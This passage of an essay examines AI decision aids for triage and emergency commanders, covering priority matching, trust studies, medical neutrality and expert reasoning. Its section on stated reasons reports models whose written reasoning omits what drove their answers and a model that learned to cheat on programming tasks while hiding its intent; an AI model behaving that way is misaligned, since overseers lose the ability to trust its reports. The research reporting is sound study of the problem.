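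DARPA has given two descriptions of whose priorities the aid should match. The 2022 plan borrowed a test from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a diseased area ends, so researchers collect many radiologists' outlines and check whether an algorithm's outline falls within their spread. The programme would compare an AI's decisions with the spread of trusted medics' decisions in the same way. But priorities have only a spread of opinion, with no equivalent of a diseased area's real edge, so falling within that spread shows only that some trusted expert might have done the same as the AI.

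DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a later, more personal version of the hypothesis, in which "a particular human" will be more willing to trust an AI that can be set to match people, as measured by whether that person delegates to it. This version matches the AI to the person delegating the decision rather than to a separate trusted expert. A veteran may fill both roles, but a newly trained medic might do better with a veteran's priorities than with their own. The programme's experiments have mostly tested whether people trust an aid that resembles themselves.

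### Measuring a medic's priorities

The first step is to choose attributes, the leanings that might explain why two competent medics differ. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took six from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts:

- Protocol focus is sticking to the rules even when an exception looks sensible.
- Fairness is treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions.
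- Risk aversion is preferring options with less spread between the best and worst outcomes.
- Continuing care is staying with current patients rather than switching to new ones.
- Moral desert is favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries. Later studies measure a similar attribute under the name merit focus.
- Utilitarianism is doing the most good for the most people.

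Next, researchers write scenarios that force a choice on one attribute. Hu and colleagues used 62 of them. In one, the only ambulance crew in a rural area has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is inside in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for one patient. Driving off with the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

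When Hu and colleagues set a language model to high continuing care, it kept the robber on board and gave two reasons, that he was already under treatment and that a medic should not judge who is worthy of care. The second reason concerns moral desert. A medic could make the same choice for either reason, and an observer could not tell which from the choice alone. Priority matching and a reasoning match differ on whether an aid should share an expert's reasons as well as the choice.

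The third step turns a medic's answers into a profile. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, concentrated on two attributes: "volume of life", how far a medic puts the number of survivors first, and "quality of life", how far a medic favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards. The researchers first summarised each attribute as a single number, but the alignment scores then fell in a narrow range, typically 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions they had designed to match perfectly. They then switched to a distribution, which records how often a medic's choices fall at each point on the scale.

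To compare a medic with an AI, they used a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the medic's distribution, q is the AI's, and m is the average of the two, then

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In a simplified case with only two kinds of choice, a medic favours the larger number of survivors in 80% of scenarios. D is then about 0.01 for an AI that does so in 70% of scenarios and about 0.28 for one that does so in 20%.

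Two decision-makers with the same distribution can still disagree about particular patients. If the medic and the AI each favour the larger number in eight scenarios out of ten, but make their exceptions in different scenarios, D is 0 even though they disagree in four scenarios out of ten, and the medic would notice those disagreements.

The profiles are also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but their first large test used about 12 per attribute and the next used 6. To make better use of so few answers, they later compared each person's choices with those of a larger group who had answered both simple and realistic questions.

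Such questions may not resemble real emergencies. In one, a medic sees two casualties and picks from five listed courses of action, whereas fire commanders rarely choose from a list. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, reply that difficult decisions violate the assumptions of recognition-based models as well as textbook ones. Their example is a hospital that received more than 200 gunshot victims after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, and whose staff had little experience with that exact problem and no good guidance. This fits the fireground study, in which commanders compared options mostly when their experience was not enough. But if priorities matter most in such cases, matching them addresses only a minority of urgent decisions.

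### Steering a language model

The simplest way to give a language model a medic's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote one set of instructions for a high level of each attribute and another for a low level. To make the model's choices more consistent, they asked it each question five times under each set and counted it against an option if the model chose that option under the opposite instructions. With the best model they tested, a version of Llama 2, the share of choices that matched the intended level rose from about 50% to 83% for high levels and 86% for low ones.

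Those figures depend on the labels. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent errors in the original 62 scenarios and built a corrected set of 200. On that set, even with their own step-by-step method, GPT-4o's choices matched high settings about 90% of the time and low settings 68%. One likely reason is that developers train models to sound fair and principled, which makes it harder to get them to give fairness less weight. Newer models may be easier to steer, but an aid with this bias would serve some medics less well than others.

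Kitware, a company that builds AI for the programme, therefore took the final choice away from the language model. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe the design. The model reads a scenario, the definition of one attribute and five similar examples with their scores. It then writes a short reason and a score for every option, and repeats this for each attribute. Adams and colleagues call this step regression because the model predicts a number. Ordinary arithmetic then picks the option whose scores lie closest to the medic's own:

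d = √ Σ (sⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is the option's score on attribute j, and tⱼ is the medic's level on the same attribute.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which changing a model's setting changes its choice. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because of those injuries. When instructed to give moral desert a high priority, it treated the other person first. Ravichandran and colleagues steered the model only through instructions, but the distance rule would work in a similar way. Suppose the model scores the two options as below. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.2 and a protocol focus of 0.8, while medic B has 0.9 and 0.4. The numbers are invented.

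| Option | Merit focus | Protocol focus | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The aid chooses to treat the thief first when matching medic A and the other person first when matching medic B. The model's scores are the same for both medics, so the aid can switch between them without running the model again. Anyone who doubts the decision can inspect the scores.

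The rule is sensitive to small scoring errors for people with moderate views. Medic C, at 0.5 on both attributes, is 0.57 from the first option and 0.50 from the second, so the aid would choose to treat the other person first. If the model had given the first option a protocol score of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the two would tie. Errors of that size are likely. When Adams and colleagues tested the design, it picked the option closest to the target in about 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the data, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The models were mostly small, and the data were moral questions from an internet forum and ratings of chatbot answers, so the test provides little direct evidence about triage.

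The rule also selects only by how closely an option's scores match the medic's. It could therefore select an option that leaves every patient worse off, unless something else has already removed that option from the list.

### Do medics trust an aid that shares their priorities?

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They measured each person's profile, showed them decisions by unnamed decision-makers and asked how much they trusted each one. The participants did not know that some of the decision-makers were AI. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life.

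The researchers then shortened the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries to make the trade-off easier to see. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same answers by comparison with the larger group, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both. The second scoring method may have revealed a real effect by measuring alignment better. But trying another method after the first has half failed also makes a chance finding more likely, so the rescored result needs support from other data.

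Support for matching a trusted expert's priorities comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus (how far someone favours patients from their own military unit), personal safety (how far medics put their own safety first when in danger), and "search or stay" (how far they would look for more casualties instead of treating the ones they have). For each participant, the researchers chose the AI settings that matched best and worst. The participant then rated decisions made under both settings and by a baseline AI with no particular setting.

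Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched people on a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. Alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Rough measurement probably hides some of the effect. If 60% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest noise, the underlying correlation would be 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37, and alignment would account for about 13% of the variation. But the study deliberately included badly matched AIs, which tends to raise a correlation. Medics choosing among several reasonable aids would see smaller differences.

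When participants had to choose which of two AIs to delegate to, they picked the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation. Some people give everyone high marks and others give everyone low marks, which weakens the correlation but does not affect a direct choice between two AIs. In a forced choice, a slight preference also counts as much as a strong one. But a forced choice cannot show whether someone would delegate at all, because a medic who would never let an AI decide still has to pick one.

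The programme's second-phase target is also 85%, so it is easy to confuse with this result. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the aim as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. That would be much harder than getting people to prefer one AI over another, and the study of 64 staff is no evidence that anyone has done it. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, however, uses the two percentages to describe how often people prefer an aligned AI to a baseline. On that reading, the study measured the right thing and reached the target figure, at least in triage.

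*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal article published online in October 2025, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It starts from the same kind of case, triage decisions on which experts disagree.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether answers to written questions predict what medics do in a more realistic virtual reality setting, where participants could move around, treat casualties in any order, and decide whom to evacuate. They report that the written assessment predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, and the urgency tags medics gave patients, along with effects of proximity and threats. This supports the claim that the attributes reflect more than how people answer questionnaires. But without the sizes of these effects, we can't tell whether a profile is good enough to guide an aid for a particular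 medic.

British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Participants answered desktop scenarios, worked through others in virtual reality, and then reviewed the decisions of a "medic". They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI, set either to match them or to differ from them. Dstl hopes an experienced medic's principles could one day guide others, so that more casualties get treatment sooner. Its account does not include results.

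Meanwhile, the programme has moved into cyber defence, where Kitware's AI has to balance keeping information secret and correct with keeping systems running. For example, disconnecting a hospital's database may stop a thief from copying records, but it also stops doctors from reading them. Competent defenders could well disagree about when to do that. They also face an opponent who could learn an aid's priorities and exploit them. Success in triage doesn't show that an aid can handle this, because wounded soldiers don't try to outwit the medic.

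### Trust and good decisions

The experiments test the prediction that people will delegate more readily to an aid like themselves. Even a strong link between alignment and trust would not show that they are right to do so, and the case for priority matching depends on that too.

Smith and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They asked 263 civilians with no medical or triage training to make triage choices, then showed them an AI's choices in similar cases. When the AI had chosen as they had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among participants recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks and 0.15 among those from Reddit, not far from the figure for military medics. The civilians trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, even though they had no expertise for it to match, so they might also have trusted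 it more if it had shared their mistakes.

The programme's researchers could answer that they never meant alignment to replace competence. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence", and DARPA (2024) says it wants AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The researchers could also argue that accuracy is meaningless where there is no right answer. That is a fair point about how much weight to give each priority. But the decision also depends on facts, such as which patient is bleeding internally and how long each can wait, and an aid can get these wrong. The experiments mostly supply such facts in writing. Cohn and colleagues also added severity scores, which made people's priorities easier to see but left out the part of triage where an aid could misread a patient.

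*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats rational delegation as a balance between how closely an agent shares one's values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it is able to do. Suppose one aid shares a medic's priorities completely but gets the facts right in only 80% of cases. A second aid gets them right in 95% of cases, but its priorities lead it to a different choice in 10% of those. If a good decision requires both the right facts and the medic's own priorities, the first aid makes one in 80% of cases and the second in 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The second aid is therefore better by the medic's own standards. The first would be better only if the second's priorities led it to a different choice in more than about 16% of the cases where it had the facts right.

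These sums wrongly assume that all errors are equally harmful, but they show why closely matching an expert's priorities can matter less than more accurate perception. According to the same paper, delegating every kind of problem requires nearly perfect agreement on values, while delegating one particular kind can make sense despite considerable disagreement. A medic might sensibly let an aid with different priorities watch forty patients for signs of bleeding, but not let it decide whom to evacuate.

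If each medic in a group uses an aid that matches them, the aid may also repeat that medic's mistakes. This problem matters more once people and aids work together in actual use.

### Medical neutrality

The most serious objection is that medics are not allowed to act on some of these priorities. The First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on all sides, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. A medic who treats a comrade before a more badly wounded enemy breaks that rule, even if the medic is experienced and many colleagues would do the same. Affiliation focus measures a medic's tendency to favour their own side in this way. Hu and colleagues' "low fairness" instructions go further, telling their model to favour members of its own group and people of high social status, and to let its reasoning reflect its "prejudices".

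Defenders can point out that measuring a leaning does not mean approving of it, and that many of the scenarios involve ties. In Dstl's example of affiliation focus, the patients have comparable injuries, so urgency cannot settle the order. But the rule does not make a soldier's unit an acceptable tie-breaker, and a medic could instead treat whoever is nearest or draw lots. There was also no tie in the case of the thief, where the model set to high moral desert passed over the more seriously injured patient.

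DARPA anticipated some of this, and from the start one of the programme's four parts was to supply legal, moral and ethical expertise and help develop military policy. Cohn and colleagues also warn that an aid that copies a strong preference for quality of life could push severely disabled patients down the list. They argue that standard doctrine has to set limits and that personal profiles should operate only within them. An aid could first rule out any option that breaks the order of medical urgency, then look for the remaining option nearest the medic's profile.

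This is a good answer, but it weakens the original argument that medics will trust an aid that decides as they would. If a medic strongly favours their own unit, a lawful aid has to decide differently, and if the programme's hypothesis is right, the medic will trust it less. A service that judged its aids by how willingly medics delegate to them would then rate the lawful aid lower. The service needs to set the limits first and accept that some medics will like the aid less because of them.

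The patient also has a stake and did not choose the medic. Someone who is bleeding gains nothing from an aid that matches the medic's views about thieves. McVay and colleagues mention that an aid could instead act as the patient's advocate and bring the patient's own priorities into treatment decisions. Such an aid makes more sense for a choice between two treatments for one patient than for triage, where several patients each have reason to want to go first.

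Two of the four attributes in the study of military staff are much less problematic. Medics can differ on whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones already found, and on how much danger to accept on the way, without ranking patients by who they are. The argument for priority matching supports an aid that matches a medic on these two attributes. The study's published correlations don't separate the attributes, so they can't show whether medics care about a match on these two or whether the effect on trust came mostly from merit and affiliation.

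## The case for matching the way experts reason

An aid can give a crew's safety the same weight a trusted captain does and still base its decision on cues the captain would never rely on. Besides priorities, an aid could match the expert's choice, the cues behind it, and the steps from those cues to the choice.

An aid that recommends withdrawal from every house built before 1920 might have matched the choice of the officer who ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet room. An aid that recommends withdrawal because the room is hot and quiet and the water is having little effect would also have used his cues, even if a neural network combined them. To match his reasoning, an aid would also have to follow his steps. It would have to classify the fire as an ordinary one at the back of the house, predict that the water would knock it down, and recommend withdrawal when that didn't happen.

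### Why cues and steps might matter

Experts can quickly check reasons given in their own terms. A fire captain with ten seconds to decide can't check a screen that shows "withdraw: 83%", only obey or ignore it. But if the screen shows that the smoke is still dark a minute after the water went on, the captain can look at the smoke to confirm it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a paper on AI for clinicians, suggests that a bare recommendation may not sway experts who judge by recognition, especially if it comes after they have made up their minds. A cue they have overlooked at least gives them something new to consider.

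An aid that uses familiar cues should also surprise people less. A captain who knows that an aid relies on the colour of the smoke can guess that burning tyres will mislead it, since they smoke black whatever the crew does. Nobody could predict the mistakes of an aid that relies on an unknown pattern in ten thousand incident reports in this way.

An aid that reasons as experts do is also more likely to keep agreeing with them in new cases. Suppose a captain withdraws crews when a floor feels weak, and an aid recommends withdrawal from old houses. In a town where the old houses happen to be the ones with weak floors, the two might agree at 95 fires out of 100. Then a builder puts up an estate with light timber floors that burn through quickly. At the first fire there, the captain withdraws the crew, but the aid recommends sending it in because the houses are new.

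On this argument, an aid should use cues that the person can understand and check, including cues that experts don't use now or can't perceive unaided. A thermal camera, for example, can show heat under a floor before anyone feels it, and a captain can learn to read the picture.

The argument for copying experts' steps is weaker. Commanders consider one option at a time partly because they have no time for more, and a computer doesn't have that limit. An aid that searched as firefighters do could have missed the rope on the overpass, just as the lieutenant did. Forming an expectation and checking it does seem to be a step worth copying, because a failed expectation is an early sign that somebody has misread the situation.

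### Programming recognition

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues that where experts do well, researchers can study how and possibly put that knowledge into algorithms. In *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration* (2005), Fan, Sun and colleagues had already tried this with Klein's model, in a program called R-CAST.

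R-CAST stores experience as a list of cases, each with cues, goals, actions and expectations. In one case, from a war game, the cues are that an approaching unit is hostile, is moving in parallel and is heading for the airport. The goals are to protect the airport and speed up the delivery of supplies, and the actions are a plan for defending the airport and one for returning to base. While carrying out these plans, the program watches for the enemy to disappear or change its pattern of movement.

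When a decision comes up, the program gathers missing information, for example by sending out a drone or asking a teammate. Meanwhile, it counts how many cues are true for each stored case and picks the case with the highest count. It then runs a simplified version of the commander's imagined test. It checks that the conditions for the plan hold, adds the plan's expected effects to its picture of the world, and checks whether they would achieve the goals. If they would, it goes ahead with the plan. If not, it starts another round of recognition.

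Counting cues is a crude way to recognize a situation. Suppose R-CAST were applied to the fire under the floor, with two invented cases stored. "Fire at the back of the house" has five cues, four of which are true. "Fire under the floor" has three cues (the room is hot, it is quiet, and the water is having little effect), all of which are true. R-CAST would pick the wrong case because it has more true cues. A designer could compare the share of each case's cues that are true instead, which gives 80% against 100%, but then a case with a single common cue would often win.

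The expectations give R-CAST a chance to correct its match. If a crucial one fails, the program goes back through all its cases, but if a lesser one fails, it only refines the match by considering a few extra cues. In most of the cases that Fan and colleagues used, a refined match kept the same goal and continued the plan already under way. The program therefore has an action ready early and improves on it if time allows, much as a commander does. *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, by Fan, McNeese and colleagues, describes a later version in which the cases form a tree from general to specific. When an expectation fails, this version can step back up a branch without searching everything again.

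To test the first version under time pressure, Fan and colleagues had graduate students defend an airport and a supply route in a simulation that ran at nine speeds. Six teams had only students. In the other six, R-CAST programs filled the intelligence, operations and supply roles, and one student told the operations program how the enemy was moving. As the pace rose, the mixed teams destroyed a much larger share of the enemy than the student teams did. At the highest speed, the task was almost impossible for students alone, while the mixed teams still destroyed 36% of enemy units. The mixed teams also did better at delivering supplies, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

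The software clearly helped, but the test can't show that expert-like reasoning was the cause. Programs pass on a report instantly, while a student has to open a window and click, and no team used a program that decided in some other way. The later test has the same limitation. In it, ten officer trainees, each working with two R-CAST programs, did better than ten pairs of trainees. *NDM-based cognitive agents for supporting decision-making teams* reports a further experiment, in which a program that collected intelligence helped by letting its teammate consider the latest information, which any fast program might do.

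The student in each mixed team also did the hardest part of the recognition. Fan and colleagues left identifying movement patterns to a person because people are generally better at spatial reasoning, so R-CAST matched cues that somebody had already recognised.

Language models can take over more of that work because they can read an untidy report. *AdaMEM* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a memory of past successful and failed attempts. One version is instructed to propose an action first and then decide whether to look up similar cases. A lookup is recommended when several actions seem possible, or when the agent's reasoning contains words like "maybe". In Klein's account, experts draw on past cases all the time and deliberate when they are unsure. This agent does nearly the reverse, since it reasons first and looks up past cases mainly when it is unsure. It therefore uses a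 component of expert reasoning without following the same steps as an expert.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

It is hard to test whether experts prefer an aid that works as they do, because no program reproduces a particular expert exactly. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst avoided this problem in an experiment with air traffic controllers by using recordings instead of a program. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment.

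Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland worked through short simulated scenes, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Two weeks later they saw the same scenes again, rotated and with new place names, and what they believed was an automated adviser proposed a solution to each. Half of the proposals replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's, which was safe but different, for instance because it moved the other aircraft. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and they reported afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

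Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. Traffic had nearly as large an effect. They accepted 74.6% of all proposals in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones, perhaps because they had less time to examine proposals when traffic was heavy. A high acceptance rate under time pressure may therefore partly reflect a lack of time to object.

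The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 proposals that were their own earlier solutions. This suggests that experts would reject even a perfect copy of their past choices a quarter of the time. The controllers might have distrusted a machine, learned something since the first session, or been inconsistent in how they solved the same problem.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, who each solved one conflict four times. Their consistency depended on how one described the solution. Eleven either always sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one or always sent it in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could easily reproduce a detail that the controller had chosen more or less at random.

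The follow-up gave weaker support for the original result. Nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the proposals based on their own solutions and 66.7% of the others, a difference of two proposals out of 18, which could be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals whatever their origin, and some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. The experienced controllers also rated the same solutions as more like their own way of working when the researchers attributed them to a human, so how similar an aid seems to an expert depends partly on how its advice is labelled.

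Westin, Borst and colleagues used machine learning in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They gave 34 Italian and Swedish controllers advice based on their own habits, on their group's habits, or on a program that minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. Each controller had first solved 36 conflicts, but these were too few to train a personal model, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

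The results varied by scene. In one Swedish scene, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice. In one Italian scene, they preferred the optimised advice and even rated it as more like what they would have done than the advice based on their own habits. Much of this seems to depend on how far apart the advice would keep the two aircraft. The target for the optimised advice was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better when the target was close to the distance they usually left.

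Explanations didn't raise acceptance. Each controller saw the advice in three forms on different runs: the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram, and both with a text giving the distance the advice aimed for. With the extra information, controllers whose usual distance was far from the proposed one tended to like the advice less. Westin and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an explanation should help people spot advice that doesn't suit them. The result also fits the argument that good reasons are quick to check, although a service that measured success by acceptance would count it as a failure.

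All of these experiments matched choices more directly than reasoning. The replayed solutions in Ireland came with no reasons, so a controller could only infer how the adviser had produced them. How much distance to leave is largely a trade-off between caution and delay, and a service could match controllers' preferences by letting them set the distance themselves, which is a form of priority matching.

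### Shared reasons and shared decisions

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026). They recruited 121 people in the US and UK, measured their values with a questionnaire, and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation.

Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because being there shows care, which matched both the person's decision and their reasons. The second also recommended going, but because it would show competence and strengthen the person's reputation, so it matched only the decision. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, so it matched the reasons but not the decision.

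When participants chose which adviser they would ask about such a dilemma, 40% of choices went to the one that shared only their reasons, 31% to the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

These figures could also mean that people looked at the recommendation and ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so people who wanted that option had to choose between them. Together those two received 60% of the choices, divided almost evenly, which is roughly what one would expect if the reasons made no difference. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, and some of those who picked the third adviser may have done so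 only because they agreed with its decision. A fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and the other reasons, would have helped to settle this.

Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would do. The preference for the third adviser weakened, and no adviser was reliably preferred. Unlike the medics in the research for DARPA's In the Moment programme, who had to delegate to one of two AIs, these participants could refuse every adviser. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message for them, and 38% of choices about who could act on their behalf. The first and last figures are directly comparable because they come from the same six tasks. Participants often refused to let an adviser act for them even when it shared their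 values and reasons.

The participants were lay people making hypothetical choices about everyday dilemmas, without time pressure. They could read three replies side by side, while a fire captain may have time to read only one line. A captain who is responsible for a crew may be less willing to delegate a decision, or more willing if the alternative is no decision.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

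Designers can match an expert's reasoning only if they can find out what it is. Careful interviews recover some of it, as they did with the neonatal nurses, but experts can be wrong about how they decide. Seven of the 14 Swedish controllers always solved their test conflict by putting aircraft A behind aircraft B. When Westin and colleagues later asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose A behind B, and four chose B behind A. Controllers often explained a solution by calling it "obvious". An aid based on their stated preferences would have contradicted what half of them consistently did.

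Language models have a similar problem. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer, but the text doesn't record everything that happens inside the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer given by the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, the written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

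Even a more capable model's written reasoning may not show what determined its advice. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A fluent account of dark smoke and weak floors is therefore weak evidence that these determined a model's advice. The aid could have learned to explain decisions as fire captains do without learning to make them the same way.

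Testers can ask a model about the situation and about the action separately. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026) does this by giving a model the same situation several times. In some runs the model answers factual questions, such as what its last action achieved or whether the rules permit a certain move, and in others it chooses what to do. A fire aid, for example, might be asked which floor the fire has reached. If it answers correctly but still sends the crew to the wrong floor, its designers can rule out a misread report as the cause. The paper notes that this method compares two responses to the same input and doesn't reveal the stages of the model's computation.

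Changing the cues provides more direct evidence. If an aid's advice stays the same when dark smoke becomes white and nothing else changes, smoke colour didn't matter in that case, regardless of the aid's explanation. The same test works on a captain, so it can compare the two without relying on either one's account. Ten cues that are each present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. A program can go through all of them. A captain could manage 56, made up of a starting case, the ten cases that change one cue and the 45 that change two. Those 56 would still miss a judgment that depends on changing three cues together, as the one in the hot, quiet room may have done.

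Steps are harder to compare than cues because different steps can lead to the same choices, so psychologists who build models of the mind also look at timing. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) explains that these models take the same inputs as people, and that researchers test their outputs, including choices and reaction times, against human data. If captains take longer over a fire that contradicts their first impression, a faithful model should too. This is a sensible test for a theory of how captains think, but a fire service has no reason to want a slower aid.

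### Rewarding steps or answers

Developers who want a model to reason like an expert also have to decide whether to reward it in training for a correct final answer or to have people or another program mark each step. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. They trained one scoring program on marks for every step and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The program trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

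Rewarding correct answers has nevertheless become the usual method for problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not relied on marking each step when training its R1 model because steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and a model can learn to exploit the program that gives the marks. Rewarding answers also leaves a model free to find methods that no expert uses. Supporters of the results standard would welcome that freedom, but it makes the model less likely to reason as experts do.

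Marking the written steps also risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in 2025 for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Many researchers therefore advise against training a model to make its written reasoning look good if people rely on that reasoning to oversee it. The advice still applied in December 2026, when the AI Security Institute judged that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

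Rewarding an aid for good decisions is difficult in emergencies, because nobody sees what the other option would have led to. Experienced commanders could still grade the steps in its reasoning, for example whether it was right to treat dark smoke as a sign that the water was missing the fire. But those grades would improve the aid's decisions only if the decisions depend on the steps it writes down. In R-CAST they do, because the cues in the matching case are the ones the program counted. Designers could get part of this benefit from a language model by having it report only the cues and leaving the choice to a separate program with a readable rule, much as Kitware does with a medic's priorities. The language model might still report a cue wrongly, but the captain can check some cues, such as the colour of the smoke, by looking.

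## The case for helping people make sense of the situation

A captain who sees that the smoke is still dark has to work out what that means. Klein and others in naturalistic decision making think aids should help with this step. If experienced people know what to do once they understand what is happening, an aid that improves their understanding should usually improve their decisions. An aid that lists options mostly gives them ones they could think of themselves.

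Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, count 183 decisions in interviews with Aegis cruiser officers about 14 real incidents. The officers were deciding what was going on in 103 of them and what to do in the other 80. They reached about 87% of their assessments by recognising familiar features and the rest by building a story that explained the facts. When choosing an action, they compared options only 5% of the time, and 14 of the 80 actions were attempts to get more information.

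These counts show where officers spend their effort, which may not be where they make mistakes. An officer could make few difficult choices between actions and still get most of them wrong. The argument therefore also needs evidence that poor understanding causes many of the mistakes.

In the 1993 collection by Klein and colleagues, Marvin Cohen argued that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer. For people who rely on recognition, that means keeping the quick first impression and guarding against its main weakness, which is that people hold on to it too long.

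### Data and frames

In 2006 Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman set out the data/frame theory of sensemaking. A frame is the explanation a person currently uses to organise the data, such as a diagnosis, a story or a type of fire. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) summarises the central idea, which is that people use data to adjust the frame and use the frame to decide which data to look for next. For example, a captain who thinks a fire is still in the basement has no reason to check the fourth floor.

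The clothes chute fire illustrates the moves in the theory:

- **Fitting data to a frame.** The captain saw fire in the chute, took it for a fire low in a vertical shaft, and expected a hose on the second floor to be above it.
- **Questioning the frame.** His crews reported that the fire had already passed them, which contradicted what he expected.
- **Keeping the frame.** He could have explained the reports away, for instance by supposing that the crews had seen only smoke. This is sometimes right, because reports can be wrong, and someone who gives up a frame at every odd report will never act.
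- **Comparing frames.** He could have held two explanations in mind and looked for something to separate them. If the fire was still inside the chute, the fourth-floor landing would be clear.
- **Replacing the frame.** He saw flames on that landing and concluded that the fire had spread along the top hallway.

An aid could help with any of these moves, for example by pointing out a report that contradicts the current frame or by suggesting a second explanation. In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller cites, the trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every explanation did not do much better. An aid built on this finding would let people form a first impression and then quickly show them whatever contradicts it.

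### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter.

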